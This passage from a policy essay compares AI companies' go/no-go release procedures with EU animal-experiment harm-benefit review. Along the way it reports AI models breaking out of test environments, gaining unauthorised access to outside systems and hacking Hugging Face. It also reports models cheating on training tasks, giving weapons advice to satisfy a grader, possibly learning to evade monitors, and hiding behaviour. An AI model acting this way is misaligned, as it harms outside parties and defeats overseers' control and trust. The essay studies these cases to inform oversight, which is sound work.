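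If marginal-risk reasoning plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. This makes it harder for two executives to excuse a dangerous release by citing competitors. But the policy does not define "major", and the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include deciding how to interpret the policy. The officer, who would otherwise need only the chief executive's agreement, might therefore decide whether the board must agree too. A simpler rule would require board approval whenever a report uses marginal risk to justify going ahead.

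OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to go ahead and accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf. This separation is weakened because the company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. A board committee provides a stronger check because it can review a decision, and the board can reverse that decision if necessary.

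At Meta, the central figures are the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer. One passage of the framework lets either of them approve a model for deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. If the director wanted another month of tests on the protein model and the Chief AI Officer did not, the framework would give the director no clear power to insist.

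Google DeepMind used to name three internal councils that took part in such decisions. Stelling and colleagues report that it replaced those names in the 2025 version with an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell which body is responsible. They also found xAI's protocol for these decisions vague.

Giving the decision to a named executive makes it clear who approved the release if it goes badly, whereas members of a large committee can each blame the others. The chief executive also knows facts relevant to the benefits, such as which hospitals or laboratories have asked for the model. But the same executive is responsible for the company's revenue. None of these arrangements gives a vote to a representative of the people who would bear the risk.

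### What European and Californian law require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria. To decide whether the systemic risks from its model are acceptable, the developer defines tiers of risk and allows a safety margin. It may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withholding it, and then assess the risks again.

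As written, this test covers only risk. A developer that had found the protein model's risk unacceptable could not proceed under the Code by arguing that the drugs were worth the risk. Benefits could still influence the decision earlier, because each developer proposes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. A developer could set a more permissive risk tier for biology because it expects the most valuable discoveries there. Maritime regulators also considered benefits when they set their limit, but others could check their calculation.

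California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal deployment. They must also explain how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively themselves. The law sets no level of risk at which they must stop, and it doesn't require them to assess benefits. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what would count as one.

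The law therefore enforces whatever a company has promised, which may discourage companies from promising much. It may not cover the one explicit rule on benefits, Anthropic's requirement that its Risk Reports include a risk-benefit determination. That rule is in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls voluntary, and Anthropic addresses legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents. If Anthropic left the determination out of a Risk Report, employees could complain and journalists could write about it, but a regulator might have no grounds for a fine.

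### How the go or no-go protocols score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the 12 policies on 65 criteria they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the company did not mention the subject, 50% means moderate detail with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. One researcher scored risk identification, analysis and treatment, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

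One criterion asks whether a company has defined how it makes go or no-go decisions. Six of the 12 companies scored 75%, four scored 50% and two scored 10%. This was the best-developed part of the companies' decision-making, but the companies did much worse at defining how much risk they would tolerate:

| Company | Go or no-go protocol | Risk tolerance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 7% | 34% |
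| OpenAI | 75% | 16% | 33% |
| Meta | 75% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 4% | 20% |
| xAI | 10% | 13% | 16% |

The first two columns of scores should be read together, because a company can describe in detail who meets, what they read and who signs off without saying how much risk would make it refuse to train or release a model. European animal research law also leaves close cases to judgment, but someone other than the applicant makes that judgment.

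The go or no-go protocol hardly affects the overall score. It makes up a quarter of the marks for decision-making, which makes up a quarter of the marks for governance, which makes up a quarter of the total. A company that abolished its protocol would therefore lose at most 1/64 of the total marks, or about 1.6 percentage points. For anyone interested in release decisions, the score on this criterion is more informative than the overall score.

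The study pays little attention to benefits. One criterion is whether a company that departs from other industries' norms for tolerable risk has justified this, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis. All 12 companies scored zero. Their policies contain no argument for why AI companies should be allowed to impose more risk than, for example, aircraft makers, and no confirmation that they don't.

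The scores have several limits. The researchers judged what companies had written, not what they did or how good their procedures were. SaferAI had helped to write the policy of G42, which scored 75% on the go or no-go criterion. Two of the leading companies have since changed their policies. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's version 2.2, which came before the rule on benefits, and Meta's earlier framework, in which a critical rating meant "stop" and not, as it does now, "develop with mitigations". The scores are better evidence of what companies would put in writing in 2025 than of how they would handle the protein model today.

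### The company procedures beside Article 38

Some parts of Article 38 have closer counterparts in AI policy than others. Safeguards are a reasonable counterpart to refinement, because both reduce the harm from a project that goes ahead. Replacement has no real counterpart in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta. Evaluators would first ask the immunologist whether cell cultures could replace the animals, but none of these policies requires the company to ask whether a less dangerous model could design the same drugs. The Directive also requires special justification for using monkeys, and Anthropic's extra requirements for marginal-risk arguments are a partial parallel.

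The table compares the remaining components, and adds the question of who decides.

| Part of the review | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted benefits | Gives them as reasons if it finds the risks justified | Not among the listed factors | Records them at the start | Refers to innovation | May cite them against a benchmark result |
| Reducing harm first | Reports safeguards and their effectiveness | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk | Safeguards must bring risk down to moderate | Makes a safety case | Sets limits on unsafe answers and dishonesty |
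| Severity classes | Capability thresholds | High and Critical, plus three legal tiers | Moderate or lower, high, critical | Critical Capability Levels | Pass or fail on benchmarks |
| Weighing harm against benefit | Required in each Risk Report, with no set method | Not required | Intended, with no set method | Intended, with no set method | Allowed as an exception |
| Later check | Reviews past reports and some internal deployments | Considers updating reports on its most capable models every six months | Updates its report if circumstances change materially | May update safety cases after release | Reviews whether it followed its framework |
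| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with board and trust | Chief executive or delegate, whom the board may overrule | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | An unnamed "governance function" | Not clearly specified |

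## Defining the decision, the alternatives and the baseline

A reviewer of the protein model needs a narrower question than whether it is good for the world, such as whether the company should open the model to everyone next month, give access only to 200 vetted laboratories, or wait until it has better safeguards. The reviewer also needs a baseline, which is what would happen if the company did none of these things. The choice of question, options and baseline can determine the result before the reviewer rates any harms.

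### Why alternatives come before weighing

Two British scientists, William Russell and Rex Burch, set out the Three Rs in *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959), and the Directive later made them a legal duty. Under the Three Rs, the applicant has the burden of proof, so the immunologist has to show why a cell culture could not answer her question.

Weighing benefit against harm can approve a needless experiment, because it compares the experiment only with doing nothing. Suppose evaluators could score everything on one scale, and the arthritis study had a benefit of 10 and a harm of 6. It would pass. But if a cell culture offered a benefit of 9 and no harm, using mice would add only one point of benefit and six points of harm. Once the applicant has ruled out the gentler methods, the remaining harm is necessary to get the result, and the evaluators can judge whether the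 result is worth it.

An AI developer biases the analysis in its own favour when it compares releasing a model with having no model at all. It can then count the model's whole value as a benefit, even if a safer model would provide most of that value.

### Replacement, reduction and refinement for a model

For a model, replacement means using a weaker or more specialised one. The developer would have to explain why drug researchers could not use a tool that designs proteins but cannot plan laboratory work or answer a student's questions about pathogens. The analogy with animal research is imperfect, because replacing an animal with a cell culture eliminates its suffering, while using a weaker model only reduces the danger. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and the developer could reject every alternative because no weaker model will match it in all of them. To prevent this, a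 reviewer could ask the developer to name the uses that justify the model and compare the alternatives on those uses alone.

The obvious alternative is often a model the developer already has. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model it calls Model 2. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos 5, which some outside partners could already use, scored 50.3%. Under a replacement test, Anthropic would have to say which research needs a model that scores 12.5 points higher.

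Reduction means fewer users or a narrower release. Harm in the arthritis study is roughly proportional to the number of mice, but harm from a model depends more on who the users are than on how many there are. If one person in a million would try to make a pathogen, a release to 20 million people would reach about 20 such people. A release to 200 people picked at random would have about a one in 5,000 chance of including one, and vetting should lower that chance further.

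Limiting the number of users does less to prevent harm that the model causes on its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, when no member of the public was using the models. An outside evaluator's test environment had an unintended internet connection, and the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

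Refinement fits AI best. It covers safeguards around a model, such as refusals and monitoring, and changes to its training data. Suppose a developer removes material about cyberattacks from a new model's training data, which lowers its score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. If the previous model scored 30%, filtering has removed a sixth of the 60-point improvement. The new model is safer than an unfiltered version would have been, but an attacker who switches to it from the older model still gains a great deal.

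Filtering is especially useful for an open-weight model, because people who download the weights can run them without the monitoring a company would use on its own servers. They could still train the model on hacking material themselves, but that takes work and skill.

Anthropic has tested what happens without this kind of refinement. It trained a model on 80 flawed practice tasks, in which models had earned rewards by cheating or could have done so. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It also gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that removing flawed tasks prevents some harm, but it doesn't show how much, because flawed tasks would make up a far smaller share of ordinary training.

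Refinement has drawbacks in both fields. The immunologist cannot freely give her mice anti-inflammatory painkillers, because the drugs would change the joint swelling she wants to study. A developer that penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it may teach the model to evade the monitor, and Anthropic modified one of its training safeguards to avoid this. Monitoring also requires substantial computing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI puts the extra computing at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored.

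The alternatives should also include waiting, because a model that is too dangerous with today's safeguards might be acceptable with better ones in six months. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in Axios's *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), argues that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of fixing the length of a delay. A developer that takes this approach has to name the standard before it starts waiting. Otherwise, it could declare at any point that it had waited long enough.

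### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the risk a model poses after safeguards, whatever other developers do. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to what other available models and tools already pose. The distinction hardly matters in experiments on mice, because if two laboratories run the same painful experiment, twice as many mice suffer, and neither laboratory can use the other's experiment to excuse its own. It matters for AI models because an attacker may need only one. If three models would already help an attacker make a pathogen, a fourth may make little difference.

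Suppose existing models and tools create a 4% chance of a catastrophic attack each year. Five developers each have a new model that would create a 5% chance if it were the only one in the world. Most people who would misuse a new model can already use something else, so each release adds only one percentage point. A regulator allows any release that adds no more than one percentage point to the risk at the time of release.

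| Release | Risk before | Added risk | Marginal test | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | 1 point | Pass | 5% |
| Second | 5% | 1 point | Pass | 6% |
| Third | 6% | 1 point | Pass | 7% |
| Fourth | 7% | 1 point | Pass | 8% |
| Fifth | 8% | 1 point | Pass | 9% |

The risk has more than doubled without anyone breaking the rule, because each release became part of the baseline for the next. An absolute limit of 2% for any one model would have stopped all five. Alternatively, the regulator could keep the marginal test but hold the baseline at 4% and give the developers a shared allowance of, say, two percentage points, in which case the third release would fail. However, developers would then have a reason to rush to release before the allowance ran out, and the most careful one might find none left.

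Absolute risk can also mislead. If thousands of people have already downloaded a model that is just as dangerous, blocking the protein model may prevent almost no attacks, while patients lose any benefit it would have brought them. A reviewer therefore needs absolute risk to see how dangerous the situation is and marginal risk to see what this decision would change. Under its policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add relatively little to the total. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report discusses both absolute and marginal risk.

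The company should measure benefits against the same baseline as harms. Suppose existing models already give drug researchers 90% of the benefit that the protein model would. If the company counts only the risk the new model adds, it should count only the remaining 10% of the benefit. Counting the full benefit against the added risk would overstate the benefit tenfold.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

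OpenAI's rules include a marginal argument. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its safeguard requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

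This clause is reasonable in part, because if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a strict safeguard may inconvenience honest users without stopping anyone else. The public acknowledgement would also usefully warn governments that standards were slipping. But "does not meaningfully increase" is a marginal test, and all five developers in the example could claim to meet it. The comparison with the rival is also weak, because if the rival blocked 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could block only 30% and still be more protective. An outside body could make the clause safer by checking OpenAI's judgement against a fixed baseline.

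Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this had not yet happened when it wrote the policy, but was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore replaced some of its earlier unilateral commitments with recommendations for the whole industry. It still promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

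Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), accept that the collective-action problem is real but worry that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning that might have moved governments or competitors to act. They expect a much weaker reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptable and defends deployment anyway. They also argue that if coordination is the main problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In August 2026 Anthropic did call for the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of coordinating its pace "as soon as possible".

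Williams and Freund reply on Anthropic's behalf with an argument about honesty. The old policy had an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. The first version applied only in an "extreme emergency", but the second covered any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had kept both the pause and the clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it was not. They conclude that it is better to admit the constraint openly. That is a fair defence of the change, but it doesn't justify any particular release. A reviewer would still have to ask whether rivals would carry on, how much safety research a delay would prevent, and whether Anthropic could do that research with its existing models. Anthropic requires approval by the board and trust when marginal risk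 plays a major role, but that approval does not answer those questions.

### Where the project begins and ends

A developer can change the result of a review by changing which models it covers. Suppose a company has a coding model with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 2, and a protein model with a benefit of 3 and a harm of 4. If they are reviewed together, they pass with a total benefit of 13 and a total harm of 6, but the protein model would fail on its own because its harm exceeds its benefit.

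A boundary can also be too narrow. The company might add users in March, add tools for planning experiments in April and loosen refusals in May. Each change could look harmless even if the combination would have failed review. A reviewer can prevent this by assessing each change together with those made since the last full review.

Anthropic's Risk Reports define benefits broadly. The February 2026 report has a section on the benefits of the company operating as a frontier AI developer, including beneficial uses of its models, making safer practices practical and informing the world about AI, and the August report has a section on the same subject. Some of these benefits belong to the company as a whole, since a research programme may depend on a series of models. But if the benefits of the whole company can justify one model, they can justify almost any model. A reviewer should ask what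 would be lost if Anthropic carried on without that model.

On the harm side, developers are more likely to draw the boundary too narrowly. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm happened during testing, before any release.

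A model can also affect its successors. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, describes guidelines that OpenAI proposed in September 2026. Under these guidelines, developers should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model's output, such as producing training data or grading other models, so that they can undo the effects. It is therefore sensible to define the project as the smallest one the company could refuse separately, and to include its testing, internal use, possible theft and influence on later models.

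### When to hold the review

The timing of a review can change its conclusion even if everyone is honest. Suppose that, on a single scale, a model would cost 5 to train, and releasing it would do 6 of harm and 9 of good. Before training, the cost and harm total 11, which exceeds the benefit of 9, so the company should not start. After training, the 5 is gone whatever the company decides, and the benefit of 9 exceeds the harm of 6, so it should release the model. Both calculations are correct, but a review held only after training will approve some projects that an earlier review would rightly have stopped.

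METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that developers typically test their models during training, before deployment and after it. Reviewers who meet before training have to rely on forecasts of the model's capabilities, which can be badly wrong. They could approve a run only up to a stated level of capability and require the developer to stop and apply again if the model passed that level. An authorisation for an animal experiment is limited in a similar way, because it covers only the severity that evaluators assigned.

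Release is the wrong trigger for a harm-benefit analysis, as Anthropic's Model 2 shows. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), reported in August that Anthropic had no plan to release the model, although it appeared more powerful than the company's best available one. Mowshowitz reports that it is for internal use only and guesses that it might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release or likely to help competitors move faster. An analysis that began only when a company proposed a release would never examine Model 2, even though its internal use could influence how Anthropic builds later models.

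A developer can also stop partway through training, as OpenAI did in the same month. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August it confirmed that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons. By 1 September it had concluded, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

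OpenAI's pause was only partial, and the company decided on it after the Hugging Face incident had already done harm outside the company. It is still evidence against the idea that competition makes slowing down impossible. OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research, and Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer. But both companies had just had embarrassing incidents, and a few weeks is much shorter than the delay considered in Anthropic's collective-action argument. The two pauses are therefore little evidence of whether either company would stop for a year while the other continued.

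Stopping partway can also save most of the investment. In February 2026, Anthropic found signs that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was learning to cheat on its training tasks, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from a saved copy. Developers save such copies regularly, and each one is a natural point for a review. If they refused to continue at that point, they would lose only the work done since the previous copy.

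OpenAI has since moved towards reviews at this stage. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing describes the proposed procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026). Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. Animal-research committees could usefully copy the written dissent. But a safety case is an argument about risk, so the training team would also need to explain what the run is for and why a smaller run or an existing model would not do.

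## Rating the harms

Before the evaluators can weigh the arthritis study, they have to judge how badly the mice will suffer. The Directive sets out four severity classes, based on what an animal is likely to feel and for how long.

| Class | What the animal is likely to experience | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | Nothing once the anaesthetic works, because staff kill it before it wakes | Surgeons test a technique on an unconscious pig |
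| Mild | Mild pain or distress for a short time | A technician scans a sedated rat |
| Moderate | Moderate pain for a short time, or mild pain for a long time | A mouse recovers from abdominal surgery with painkillers |
| Severe | Severe pain, or moderate pain for a long time | A toxicity test continues until animals die of the poison |

Anything that hurts less than a competently inserted needle falls below the scale. Evaluators rate the worst effects an individual animal is likely to suffer after the applicant has applied all appropriate refinements. The number of animals makes no difference to the rating, so the arthritis study would be rated moderate with 18 mice or 1,800.

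### Duration, repetition and cumulative suffering

The Directive's examples show how time changes a rating. A metabolic cage is a small enclosure for collecting an animal's urine and droppings. Less than 24 hours in one is rated mild, up to five days with moderate restriction of movement is rated moderate, and a long period with severe restriction is rated severe.

The immunologist wanted to let the arthritis run for eight weeks instead of four. The mice might be no lamer in the eighth week than in the fourth, but under the Directive, moderate pain counts as severe if it is "long-lasting". The Directive doesn't define that term in days or weeks, so her evaluators would have to decide whether eight weeks counts as long-lasting.

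Assessors must also consider how often staff repeat a technique, how many techniques they combine and how the suffering accumulates. One blood sample barely troubles a rat, but daily samples, injections and a month alone in a cage may together deserve a higher severity class than any one of them would. The Directive has no formula for adding up these harms, and a formula might mislead because animals respond differently to repetition. By the tenth injection, an animal may be calmer than at the first because it has learned to cooperate, or more frightened because it has learned to expect pain.

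Suffering can also accumulate across experiments. A laboratory may normally reuse an animal only if its earlier procedures were mild or moderate, it has fully recovered, and the next procedure will not be severe. A vet must advise on the reuse, taking into account everything the animal has been through.

### Animals nobody has observed before

A geneticist who disables an unstudied gene cannot know whether the pups will be healthy, blind or in constant pain. The Directive therefore treats creating a genetically altered line as a procedure if the animals may suffer, even if nobody ever experiments on them.

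Under the European Commission's reporting rules, a new line of genetically altered animals counts as established only once it has passed on the alteration stably for at least two generations and had a welfare assessment. After that, ordinary breeding of the line remains a regulated procedure only if the assessor expects harmful effects. The first rating is therefore provisional, and the geneticist has to observe the animals before anyone relaxes the controls.

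Nobody has observed a new frontier model before either, and Anthropic has used a similar precaution. According to Mowshowitz, it gave Model 2 a limited deployment in places with better controls before deploying it widely among its staff. The review before the limited deployment was much shorter than a full one, and most or all of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic can be less sure of containment than a geneticist who keeps a new line in one room while she learns about it, since its models have already reached outside systems during tests.

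### Harms the classes leave out

The severity classes measure suffering, so they give no weight to death itself. Under the Directive, killing an animal solely for its organs or tissues also does not count as a procedure. According to the European Commission, breeders and laboratories in the EU killed about 12.6 million animals in 2017 that they had bred for research but never used. That was more than they used that year. Defenders of the omission argue that a painless death involves no suffering, and that a mouse has no plans that death could frustrate. Critics reply that death takes away whatever good life the animal would have had. If they are right, non-recovery procedures can do more harm than mild ones.

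Housing counts towards the severity class only if a procedure restricts an animal more than the ordinary standards allow. The 60 healthy mice in the immunologist's comparison group will spend their lives in cages, but their severity class does not reflect any harm from that. A full account of the harm should include their confinement, even though separate rules already govern cages, because the mice would not be caged without research like hers.

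Loss of dignity is harder to rate because the animal may not feel it. Swiss law protects animals' dignity and requires justification for humiliating an animal, greatly changing its appearance or abilities, or using it excessively as a mere instrument. A mouse altered to glow green under ultraviolet light, but otherwise healthy, might suffer nothing that the EU classes cover, yet a Swiss reviewer could still ask whether the alteration was justified. The objection is that reviewers cannot observe how much dignity a mouse has lost, so their ratings may only reflect their own distaste.

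AI developers also leave harms out. Anthropic's August Risk Report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the core threats, though he understands the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own. A narrow list makes careful analysis possible, but an executive who reads only the final ratings will in effect treat every other harm as zero. The simplest remedy is to list the excluded harms beside the ratings, with the reason for excluding each one.

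### Why the animal classes do not fit the gravest AI harms

The immunologist's evaluators can be nearly certain that the mice will suffer, because the experiment is designed to make them lame. They also know that the harm is limited to 180 mice in one laboratory, none of which would live more than a few years anyway. If a mouse suffers more than expected, a technician can see it and end the experiment for that animal the same day.

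The protein model will probably never contribute to a pandemic. If it did, the harm would not be limited as it is in an animal experiment, and most of the victims would be people who had never used the model or heard of the company. Like mice in an experiment, they would have had no say in the decision, but evaluators of an animal experiment know which animals will suffer and can send a vet to examine them.

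When a company harms outsiders, the usual legal remedy is to make it pay afterwards. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in cases where no court could enforce an award. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and even a much smaller catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay. Developers therefore cannot judge how serious a risk is by the damages they would expect to pay.

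These differences cause three problems for a severity scale. The Directive's classes describe what an animal is *likely* to experience, so a release with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic would get the lowest class. If reviewers rated the worst possible outcome instead, almost every frontier model would get the highest class. Reviewers need to record the probability of a harm separately from its size.

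The top class is also too wide. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers both a disaster that kills 5,000 people and one that kills 50 million, which is 10,000 times larger. A useful scale for AI would distinguish thousands of deaths from millions.

Finally, experience corrects a bad rating much more slowly for a frontier model. The immunologist will know after a few weeks whether "moderate" was right. But a decade without catastrophe would barely help anyone tell whether a model's annual risk of causing one was 2% or 0.2%, because the chance of such a decade is 82% in the first case and 98% in the second.

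More ordinary AI harms are closer to the animal case. If a model gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 10,000, its developer can count the cases, see how bad they are and correct its estimate within months. Mild, moderate and severe classes could work well for these harms.

### How developers reach a rating

For each threat, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) starts with a threat model (an account of who or what could cause a catastrophe and how) and ends with a verbal label for the remaining risk.

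The threat model for novel weapons involves a group with moderate resources, such as a team with expert backing, that makes a chemical or biological weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. The test results for Claude Opus 4.6 were mixed. It scored 0.60 on a test of creative biology, compared with 0.14 for people with doctorates. But in a trial where experts had to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, the results averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided in advance to treat 1.8 or more as reassuring. An outside specialist's two-day session with the model suggested that it was good at summarising research quickly but poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones.

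Anthropic rated the risk "low", with substantial uncertainty. The rating relied on the model's weaknesses because the company had not yet extended its strongest filters to all the uses this threat might involve.

A rating of this kind depends on tests, which can make a model look weaker than it is. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of the chemical and biological rating for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, estimates that in a test comparing the model with human scientists, the scientists had two to 10 times more resources. The model had one million tokens (pieces of text) to work with, which would cost about $50 on the related Fable 5.1, while such scientists earn $150 to $250 an hour. The review recommends giving the model a larger budget and showing how its score changes. It also objects that no third party assessed this risk. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase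 Biological Weapons Risk* argues more broadly that flawed assessments understate what models already contribute.

Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted 11 months. Mowshowitz says roughly 50,000 people were involved, and explains that the filters skipped the contractors' traffic because it was labeled as internal use. The exchanges may all have been harmless, but a rating that assumed the filters covered everyone would have been wrong throughout that period. Anthropic's main worry was that it might have made similar mistakes elsewhere.

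### What "very low" and "low" mean

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage by its models and from known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August it raised its rating for misalignment, the category that had replaced sabotage, to "low". Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz reports that automated research and biological weapons were also rated "low", so threats with different probabilities and consequences received the same rating.

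He also points out that the labels have no strict definition. He is inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium", but without a definition neither he nor Anthropic can show that the other is wrong. If "low" meant a chance between one in 10,000 and one in 100 per decade, they could at least argue about the evidence.

METR, an outside reviewer, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the label "very low", though METR had no complaint about how Anthropic had presented its evidence. Anthropic had argued mainly that its models were far from fully automating research. METR replied that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, and that this could also be dangerous.

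For misalignment, Anthropic made its August reasoning more formal. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains the method, which splits the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is a product:

Risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

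Anthropic rated most of the terms in words. For known misalignment, it rated the probability high, because it has seen examples, but the unprevented share and the expected harm low. For unknown misalignment across many situations, it rated the probability "very low" and the unprevented share "somewhat low", but gave no rating for the expected harm. The formula shows which claims the conclusion depends on, but readers can't calculate a result from it because the ratings aren't numbers and one is missing.

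The final label also combined the level of danger with the strength of the evidence, so a reader who sees only the label cannot tell which has changed. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. This caution was sensible because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists serious limitations, including that models might be better at hiding their behaviour than the company believes.

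### The estimate for novel biological weapons

In August, Anthropic estimated the risk from one threat, a catastrophe caused by a novel biological weapon. According to Mowshowitz, it divided the path to catastrophe into three steps. It gave each threat actor, such as a state with a secret weapons programme, a 1–10% chance of attempting to develop such a weapon, and each attempt a 1–10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19. If an attempt succeeds, it estimated a 5–20% chance per decade that someone uses the weapon or releases it by accident.

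For a single actor that makes one attempt, the calculation is:

| | Attempt | Success | Use per decade | Chance per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 1% | 1% | 5% | 1 in 200,000 |
| High end | 10% | 10% | 20% | 1 in 500 |

Mowshowitz reports totals that are 10 times higher, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. He gives no number of actors and asks how many there are, but 10 actors would produce these totals. At the high end, the risk is about 0.2% a year.

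Anthropic gives the example of a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19, which could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage each year. It expects a novel weapon to do at least 10 times as much damage as COVID-19, although it considers human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible. A 0.2% annual chance of an event 10 times as damaging as COVID-19 has twice the expected damage of Anthropic's example. The word "low" has to cover both this level of expected damage and the bottom of the range, where it is 400 times smaller.

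None of these figures measures the risk that Anthropic's models add, because a state could attempt all three steps without AI. Mowshowitz's account also doesn't specify whether the 1–10% chance of success assumes help from a model. If it does, the high-end total risk for 10 actors is 2% with AI. If their chance of success without AI were 9%, the total risk without AI would be 1.8%, so AI would add 0.2 percentage points. If their chance of success without AI were 5%, AI would add 1 point, or 1.5 points if it also doubled the chance of an attempt from 5% to 10%. Any one developer would be responsible for only part of the increase.

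GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* separates the two figures for a different threat, an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. Its estimates draw on historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. If AI increased the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual probability of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The paper estimates that this increase would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

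The figures still rest on judgement, but they estimate what a developer needs to know, which is what changes if AI gains a particular ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* used the same approach in a survey of 46 experts and 22 experienced forecasters. Respondents estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that models had reached certain capabilities or that particular safeguards were in place. The experts predicted a substantial increase in risk if models passed certain tests.

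### Objections to multiplying the steps

Mowshowitz is suspicious of arguments that something is unlikely because several unlikely things must happen first. An analyst can make a disaster look unlikely by dividing it into more steps. If a step with a 10% chance is split into two and the analyst assigns 10% to each, the estimated probability of the disaster falls tenfold, though the actual risk is the same. Three steps are not many, but the estimate can still be too low if any of the figures is.

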